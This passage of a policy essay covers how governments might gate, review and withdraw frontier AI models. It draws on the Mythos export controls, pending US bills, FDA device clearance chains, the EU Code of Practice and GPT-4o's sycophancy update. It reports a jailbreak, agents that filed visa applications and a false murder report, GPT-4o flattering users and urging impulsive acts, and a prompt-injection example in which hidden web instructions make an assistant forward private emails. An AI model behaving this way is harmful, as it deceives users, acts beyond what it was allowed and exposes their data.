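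SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier. It could not easily separate its customers by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, writes that the government acted after Amazon gave it a report on a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that allowed access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. The White House then became concerned about China's access to the model. If the report was accurate, officials had good grounds to act quickly. Nationality was still a poor basis for restricting access, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak while a British hospital's security team lost the use of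 the model for defence.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". Anthropic's models were still offline that day, so OpenAI had an example of what the government could do to a company.

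The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced by Willison (2026), and access returned the next day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The controls had lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 had spent 12 days in limited preview.

The GPT-5.6 episode was much less disruptive than the action against Anthropic, whose customers lost two models overnight. Officials intervened before GPT-5.6's general release, so nobody had to give up a tool they were already using, and the partners could start work. This is a good practical reason to settle objections before launch, although OpenAI agreed to its delay under the implied threat of similar action.

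### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". It says Trump now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them, all without clear authority from Congress. The Center argues that a program isn't voluntary when the administration punishes companies that refuse and presses others to join.

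The Center's main worry is favouritism. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center argues that without public rules, a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or secretly give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

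The administration can point out that the order says it creates no licensing requirement. OpenAI said it delayed its release in response to a request, and both companies' models reached the public within weeks. Two episodes in one month do not prove that every developer now needs permission. The clearest test would be for a developer to refuse a request and release its model anyway, but OpenAI had little reason to take that risk.

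The arrangement had the force of a gate for GPT-5.6 but lacked most of a gate's other features. Outsiders did not know the criteria for passing, the deadline or what would happen if officials failed to decide. A company had no obvious way to appeal. A licensing law would normally settle these matters, so the informal system gives officials more freedom in some respects than licensing would.

The framework that was supposed to supply the details has not resolved this. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that a left-right coalition wanted the White House to publish the framework and that open-source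 developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released it on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center's article, so both articles give the same critic's view.

Security is not a good reason to keep developers from knowing how long a review can last or who makes the decision, because publishing those rules would give an attacker very little. There may be a security case for hiding the test itself.

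Since then, the administration has moved towards firmer oversight, mostly without new legal duties. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. On 4 October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports and has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, so its advice is due in February 2027.

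The task force has already told companies that reporting is compulsory, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department and sent a false murder report to police in Philadelphia. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the task force specified no penalty for reporting late. Without a stated penalty, compliance depends on what companies think the government might do to them, as it did in the review of GPT-5.6.

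The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October *Telegraph* report that the administration is again allowing American developers to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, after having asked them not to.

On 3 December, officials and the accord's signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These deadlines are more concrete than the original accord, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor. But the accord remains voluntary, and missing a deadline does not bar a release.

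### State laws and China's filing system

California, New York and Illinois regulate the most advanced models through disclosure. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to Latham & Watkins. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, falls between the two thresholds.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

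*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. This makes sense given the early uncertainty, provided somebody acts on what the reports reveal. A $1 million fine would not deter a company worth hundreds of billions from a launch it badly wanted, though the publicity might.

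China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The filing is formally a registration, but in practice officials examine the service and can delay its launch. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers to pass, with political content among the main concerns. China's system shows that a state can review chatbots before their public release and can use the same review to control what people read.

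### Bills before the new Congress

Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a law. The leading proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The bill uses the 10²⁶ threshold and, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

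The original version would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about risk, which could have removed much of California's law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. She would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

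A Senate draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar also addresses catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a separate AI bill in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A bill they had introduced a year earlier, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have barred a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it took part in a federal evaluation program, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Hawley also plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll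 Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Even without a gate, liability gives a company that expects to pay for damage a reason to hold back a risky system, but it does little about damage larger than the company could pay for.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models and submit them to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no other agency or official could suspend it.

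Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in these limits, since the draft would have kept the Commerce Department from shutting down Fable and Mythos by letter.

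A damage threshold of $1 billion is low for a widely used product, though it looks very high for a single attack. A fault that cost each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users 84 cents would exceed it, but a faulty payment feature would still not qualify because it is not one of the three listed causes. The draft is designed for decisive risks and does not cover accumulative ones. A slow decline in people's ability to check what they read, for example, is not a listed cause and would never be imminent.

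The November elections made legislation more likely but not certain. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January 2027. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing legislation will be difficult because Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

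| Design | Trigger | What the developer owes | Must the regulator agree first? | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | 10²⁵ training operations | Notice within two weeks, and a Model Report by market launch | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designation at 45 million monthly users, then each critical new feature | A risk assessment every year and before the feature | No | The Commission can order interim measures and fine |
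| Executive Order 14409 | A secret test of cyber ability | Nothing, but it can offer up to 30 days' access | No | None in the order. The government used export controls. |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations, then each new release | A published report, and reports of incidents | No | None, only fines |
| China's filing system | Launch of a public service that can influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing | In practice, yes | Officials can hold up or halt the service |
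| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for large developers | Audits, risk assessments and reports of incidents | No | The government could halt dangerous deployments |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 serious casualties | Tests and outside evaluation | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Only the Digital Services Act has a trigger based on reach, and lawmakers did not write it with AI assistants in mind. The designs written for AI are mostly triggered by a powerful new model. That is reasonable for addressing the risk of cyberattacks, but it leaves the growth of an existing assistant largely unregulated.

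### Should a developer need permission?

Prior approval has two advantages over a power to stop a system already in use. The regulator can refuse before people depend on the system, when refusal is least disruptive. The developer also has to produce the evidence, whereas a regulator that intervenes later has to build the case itself. Once a model's weights are published, later intervention achieves almost nothing. An approval requirement also binds all competitors in the country, so a cautious company does not fall behind a less cautious one.

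Approval at launch is much less useful against harms that develop over years, because no evidence of them exists yet. To address these, a law would have to require a new approval when use reaches a certain level or the assistant gains a new capability. This is possible in principle, since the Digital Services Act already uses similar triggers for assessments, but each extra approval strengthens the usual objections to requiring approval.

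Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a 30-day wait takes up a third of the time before the next one replaces it. Hospitals and banks also have to wait for a tool that could find flaws in their software. The preview of GPT-5.6 shows how to reduce this problem by letting selected defenders use a model while officials examine it. Reviewers may find an easy jailbreak in 12 days, but that is too little time to examine harms that develop slowly.

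American merger law offers a middle course between requiring approval and only requiring a report. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. They can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they generally have to persuade a court to block the deal. A similar rule could require a developer to give notice and wait before letting an assistant spend money on behalf of more than 45 million people. But an understaffed regulator would let the feature through by failing to reply, so a waiting period suits steps that the developer can reverse, not the publication of dangerous weights.

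Favouritism is a more serious objection, because a government that controls releases also has power over the companies that make them. The Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute share this concern despite their different politics. Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a government with wide discretion could shut down a model because it disliked what the model wrote. Cato wants an objective threshold of harm and a hearing before a judge. The Center for American Progress proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule a restriction.

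Cato acknowledges that such safeguards would slow the response to an emergency. One way to limit the delay is to let officials suspend a model immediately, but only briefly unless a judge agrees to extend the suspension. Under a 14-day limit, for example, the Commerce Department could still have dealt with the jailbreak on the first day, but it would have had to justify its order against Anthropic in court by 26 June.

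A clear threshold is harder to provide. Cato prefers Anthropic's figures because officials have little room to reinterpret them. But a billion dollars in damage is easy to measure only after it happens. Before then, someone has to estimate how likely it is, and two honest experts may differ by a factor of a hundred. A judge can check whether officials followed the rules and gave reasons, but will often have to rely on experts for the rest.

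Most of those experts work for the companies. A regulator that cannot judge the evidence may approve whatever a developer submits and give customers false assurance. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds and does not make clear who has the resources for the technical work. In the Mythos case, the warning reportedly came from Amazon, not from a government test.

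A regulator that lacks expertise can partly make up for it by using independent evaluators, other countries' institutes and reports from rival companies, though each has limits. Rivals gain from each other's delays, and an evaluator that needs the next contract may hesitate to fail a client, even if its fee does not depend on the result. The regulator could remove much of that pressure by assigning evaluators to companies itself. Weak expertise is also a reason not to rely on a power to stop a system after launch, since officials who cannot assess a model beforehand are unlikely to recognise the danger quickly afterwards.

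A law that covers every company selling in a market, wherever it is based, gives developers less reason to move to countries with looser rules, as critics warn they will. The EU's rules work this way, and CSET thinks companies are unlikely to avoid them by training a separate model for each jurisdiction, because training large models is so expensive. A company can still launch late in Europe or stay out. A small market that imposes a strict gate on its own is therefore likely to get fewer products without making them safer elsewhere.

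Rules on sales also do little to control published weights. Someone in Paris can download a foreign developer's model without dealing with any company the Commission can fine. A government can block publication only by developers under its jurisdiction, so an approval rule for weights needs agreement among the few countries where companies can train such models.

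## Keeping updates from passing unchecked

An approval covers the version of a system that the assessors examined, and a developer may replace that version within a week. A rule that passes any update about as safe as the version before it would let small losses in safety compound. Suppose each update may be up to 5 percent worse than its predecessor on some measure of harm, such as the share of answers that give dangerous medical advice. After ten updates, the rate could be about 63 percent higher than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every update passed. After a year of weekly updates, it could be more than twelve times the original.

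If the rule instead compares every update with one fixed version, the total rise cannot exceed 5 percent, however many updates there are. A fixed baseline also makes drift easier to detect. Suppose the original version gives dangerous advice in one answer in a thousand. With a standard test, the developer would need about 6.4 million answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent rise. Ten such rises in a row compound to 63 percent, which the developer could detect with the same probability using only about 52,000 answers from each version. A developer that compares only neighbouring versions may therefore find no significant difference in any of the ten comparisons.

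The developer has to keep the old version available for testing. If an update adds a feature that the old version lacked, such as the ability to make payments, the developer cannot compare the two versions on that feature. The developer then needs a new baseline, which should be a version that has passed its own full assessment.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

American medical device regulation shows how a long chain of comparisons can go wrong. In 1976 Congress divided devices into three classes by risk and intended the riskiest, class III, to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Many other devices can use a lighter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device has "substantial equivalence" to an earlier one, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and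 so may its own predicate, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976.

Congress allowed class III devices to use this route temporarily, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule an end to the exception. Nineteen types of class III device, including metal-on-metal hip implants, could still use the route in December 2012. The FDA had cleared one of these implants, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study.

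Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace the ASR XL back through 95 devices over more than five decades. They found two weaknesses in the chain, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Each of the ASR XL's three main features matched some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The chain also ended in three pre-1976 hip implants that had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients so often needed a repeat operation.

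Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat operations with the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13 percent within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide the next year. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the difference appeared in the Australian data after nine months.

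A fixed baseline alone would not have protected these patients, because the oldest hips in the chain had failed too. A finding of equivalence meant only that the FDA considered the new device no less safe than its predicate. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), the predicate could even be a device its maker had recalled, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had ruled against it. A baseline therefore has to be a version that somebody has tested and found acceptable.

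One failed implant does not show how often the 510(k) route goes wrong, and requiring a clinical trial for every new screw or coating would delay improvements. But long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. A chat assistant updated weekly could go through seven generations in under two months.

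*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for this gradual change through repeated clearances, each based on a slightly different device. AI devices are now part of these chains of clearances. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024 relied on 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which did not use machine learning.

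### Approving changes in advance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. For software that its maker retrains every month, this would mean filing every month or holding back improvements. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

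- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, how often it expects to make changes, and whether staff or the software itself will make them. It also states whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks, and how it will inform users.
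- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

For example, a plan for software that looks for skin cancer in photographs from two camera models might allow a third, provided that accuracy on a specified set of images stays above a stated figure. If the software passes, the maker records the result and releases the update without a new submission. If it fails, the maker cannot release the update under the plan. Ignoring the plan would generally put the device in breach of the law, and the FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use it to turn the skin software into a test for eye disease. The maker also generally needs the FDA's agreement to change the plan itself.

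To guard against drift, *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the US Code requires a company that wants to use such a device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. But if the maker later submits the changed device and the FDA clears it, that version can become a predicate. When the FDA reviews the later submission, it does not intend to reassess changes that followed the plan, although it will look at how the device now performs. A chain of predicates can therefore continue, with the FDA reviewing each one but not every change between them.

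A general assistant is harder to fit into such a plan because it has no narrow intended use. Its developer could still describe and test many routine changes beforehand, such as adding a language or moving to faster hardware. But the developer could not write a useful test for effects it does not foresee, and an April 2025 update to ChatGPT had unforeseen effects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

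GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but, as with the hip implant, nobody had established that the parts were safe in combination. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

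The update did well in OpenAI's standard automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had added to the training, so the trial was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to please people too much. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, so comparing the update with a fixed baseline would not have helped.

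Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impression and chose to launch.

1. On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
2. By Sunday it was clear from early use that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, to reduce the harm quickly.
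3. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback began quickly, four days after the release, but ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users. The fault was also easy to see in individual conversations, whereas a small, steady decline in how often people check answers would not have stood out over one weekend.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be small. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides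 how much weight to give a tester's doubts when the measured results are good.

### Measure 7.6 of the EU Code

Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents or near misses, and the arrival of much better tests.

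When a deliberate change undermines the case in this way, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before the change goes live. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. If something else undermines the case, such as an incident, the developer only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time.

A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, whether or not it thinks anything material has happened. This catches small changes that the developer has dismissed one at a time. There are three exceptions:

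- The model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

Under the first exception, an unchanged model could gain hundreds of millions of users without a six-monthly update. The developer would then have to recognise the growth as a material change in use.

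Measure 7.6 might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, even if the Code had existed in April 2025. Further training that changes a model's tendencies is one of the grounds it lists, but the developer decides whether a change is material, and OpenAI expected this one to be subtle. Sycophancy is also not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could have linked sycophancy to manipulation or to public mental health, which the Code mentions as a possible source of further risks.

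### Does Appendix 2 prevent drift?

Appendix 2 sets the conditions for calling a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on quick tests of relevant abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference, for example in its tools or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. The developer must also allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty. A model that meets these conditions is exempt from the six-monthly reports and from testing by independent outside evaluators.

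Suppose model B qualifies for a lighter assessment by comparison with model A, and the developer then wants to compare model C with B. Small permitted differences could add up over successive comparisons. The Code limits this because a reference model must normally have completed a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. If B's lighter assessment does not count as full, C has to be compared with A, and the baseline stays fixed. However, the Code does not expressly exclude a model that relied on the exemptions, so a developer could argue that B completed everything required of it and is therefore a valid reference for C.

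Even on the strict reading, a developer can move the baseline by putting B through a full assessment. This is less worrying because B must then meet the developer's own limit on acceptable risk, not just resemble A. Total drift stays within that limit unless the developer loosens it.

Appendix 2 also has a weakness similar to that of the pre-1976 hips. A model can serve as a reference without a full assessment if it was on the market before the Code was published (10 July 2025, according to the European Commission). The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. But the developer may be unaware of problems because the model was tested too little. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or fully assess the model that relied on it.

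The AI Office could close most of these gaps by accepting a model as a reference only if it had a full assessment without exemptions. American law applies a similar principle to devices with change control plans.

### When another company makes the change

Several companies can also modify the same model in turn. One firm might adapt a developer's model for customer service, and another might adapt that version for debt collection. Under EU rules, a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider, with duties for the modified model. A company that makes smaller changes doesn't take on those duties, so a series of small modifications could leave nobody responsible for assessing their combined effect.

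The amount of retraining is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, as the cheap removal of Llama 2-Chat's safety training showed. A better rule would also depend on whether the modification removes safeguards, adds tools or applies the model in a new field. Samwald and colleagues expect developers to cooperate with companies that modify their models and to give those companies a way to report serious incidents, but these reports usually arrive after the harm has occurred.

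### Sorting a change

A developer needs a quick way to decide which updates require a full assessment. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations, which is too long for weekly updates. The following procedure combines the fixed baseline with the idea of a change control plan.

1. List every difference between the new version and the last fully assessed one, including earlier minor changes, and test them together.
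2. Check whether an approved plan covers the latest change. If it does, and the new version passes the plan's tests, the change is *pre-approved*.
3. If no plan covers it, ask whether it could affect what the system can do, how it tends to behave, what it can reach or how people use it. If not, and the total difference from the baseline stays within the allowance, the change is *minor*.
4. Treat everything else as *material*, and complete a full assessment before release. The new version becomes the baseline only if it passes.
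5. If an experienced tester reports a problem that nobody can explain, treat the change as material until somebody can.

The same kind of change can fall into any of the three classes.

| Change | Minor | Pre-approved | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Swap one weather service for another with the same data | Add a read-only source of public information, of a type listed in the plan | Let the assistant send money |
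| Longer memory | Repair a fault that loses saved notes | Extend memory from 30 to 60 days, after tests with histories that long | Keep years of conversations and use them unprompted |
| New system prompt | Correct a product name | Use wording that has passed the plan's tests | Tell the assistant to be warmer or to persist when it meets an obstacle |

A new tool needs to be reviewed together with the tools the assistant already has. Even a read-only web search can return a page containing hidden instructions from an attacker. If the assistant can already read a user's email and send messages, those instructions might make it forward private emails. Adding web search would then be a material change for this assistant, although it might be pre-approved for one that can only answer questions.

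Giving an assistant a longer memory can change how it behaves, even though it may look like a change to a single setting. OpenAI found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Short test conversations on new accounts would miss this problem because the assistant has nothing to remember. The developer would have to test with long histories, real or simulated, and then release the feature in stages, since growing dependence on an assistant that knows a person well may take months to appear.

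Changing a system prompt takes minutes and requires no training, so a company could easily leave such changes out of its review. Yet OpenAI curbed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy overnight by changing the system prompt, and a badly chosen prompt could cause a similar problem just as fast. A full assessment before release would have delayed that repair by weeks. The review therefore needs an emergency route that lets a developer immediately restore an assessed version or restrict a feature. Other urgent repairs could go live for a few days while being assessed.

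Developers will be tempted to call changes minor, because a material change can delay them by a month. Each quarter, an outside assessor with access to the test results and the testers' comments could recheck a random sample of the changes labeled minor. If the assessor finds that several were material, the developer could temporarily lose the right to classify its own changes.

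## Reviewing and withdrawing systems in wide use

Checking every update would still miss a harm that grows while the system stays the same. Suppose all of a hospital's doctors can summarise patients' records when it starts using an AI assistant for the task. If a tenth of the doctors with this skill leave each year and nobody teaches their replacements, 59 percent of the doctors would have the skill after five years and about 35 percent after ten. The assistant might pass the same safety tests every year, because the change is in the hospital's staff. A gate before release could not have detected the loss, because the loss had not yet begun.

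Someone therefore has to examine the system again once people depend on it, and a rule has to say when.

### Putting a date on a slow process

The simplest rule is to require a review at fixed intervals. Every two years, for example, the regulator would have to publish a decision on whether a system may stay in use as it is, based on figures that the developer and its largest customers must supply. Outsiders can easily see whether the decision appeared on time, and the review happens even if neither the system nor its number of users has changed. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a developer can skip its six-monthly reports while a model stays the same. One weakness of fixed reviews is that a system already in use usually stays in use if the regulator does nothing. The rule could instead close the system to new customers until the decision appears.

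A regulator can also require a review when use reaches a set level. A rule requiring one at 50 million weekly users and at every doubling after that would have produced five reviews of ChatGPT so far, the latest at 800 million. The developer would have to give notice as it approached each level, and use could not grow past that level until the regulator decided. This limit is mild because existing users keep the tool. But only three more reviews could follow, since a fourth would require 12.8 billion users, and people could keep handing more of their work to the system long after the last review. Levels set within a single field are better suited to slow harms. For example, a regulator could review a medical assistant when a tenth, a quarter and half of the country's hospitals use it.

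A permission that lapses on a stated date, unless the developer applies to renew it and the regulator agrees, puts the burden on the developer. Legislators also set expiry dates on their own rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft bill that would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it.

A regulator could not credibly threaten to switch off an assistant with a billion users, so its developer would expect its permission to be renewed. The permission should therefore cover a use that the regulator could withdraw, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency. If the permission lapsed, hospitals could first stop extending the assistant to new wards, then have six months to return to their previous way of ranking patients.

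A careless rule for missed deadlines can defeat the purpose of permissions that expire. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before its release or after a substantial modification, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This default protects companies from a slow agency at launch, but if it applied to expiring permissions, it would renew every one that an understaffed regulator failed to examine.

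| Method | When the decision falls due | Who must act | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date review | Every two years, for example | The regulator, using figures from the developer and large customers | Use continues, unless the rule bars new customers |
| Review at a level of adoption | When use reaches the level | The developer gives notice, and the regulator decides | Use stays at that level |
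| Lapsing permission | On the expiry date | The developer applies, and the regulator must agree | The permission ends |

### What a review could measure

In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

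The paper leaves open two questions that a regulator would need to answer. Nobody knows at what level of these measures people lose the ability to recover their influence. It is also unclear how to distinguish a tool that extends people's abilities from one that displaces them. The paper's two national figures, for consumer spending and labour's share of income, come from sources dated 2024 or earlier, so they can't show what effects assistants have had since.

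National figures also give little information about any one product, so a review of a single system needs indicators that an inspector can collect in a workplace.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What can mislead the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance for essential work | The share of urgent cases that staff cannot complete on a day without the system | Managers' estimates, if nobody has tried such a day |
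| Loss of skills | Unaided results on a comparable set of cases each year | The most confident staff may volunteer for the test |
| Concentration among suppliers | The share of essential services whose main and backup systems use one developer's models | Products with different names may share a model |
| Decisions no person checks | The share that take effect before anyone reads them, plus the share of planted errors that staff miss | A click on "approve" may count as a check |

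Records can show that somebody approved every decision even when staff missed many errors. An inspector can plant errors to measure how many staff catch. If staff catch 50 out of 200, their checks stop only a quarter of such errors. The inspector has to use copies of real cases or intercept the errors before they affect anyone.

No single indicator is enough to decide whether to restrict a system. Doctors at a hospital that uses an AI assistant may lose a skill that no longer matters, as most people have lost the ability to work out square roots by hand. The loss becomes worrying when the hospital also has no second supplier and cannot treat urgent cases when the assistant is unavailable.

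### OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o

A recent protest provided some data on how deep people's relationships with AI systems go. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations opened in GPT-5.

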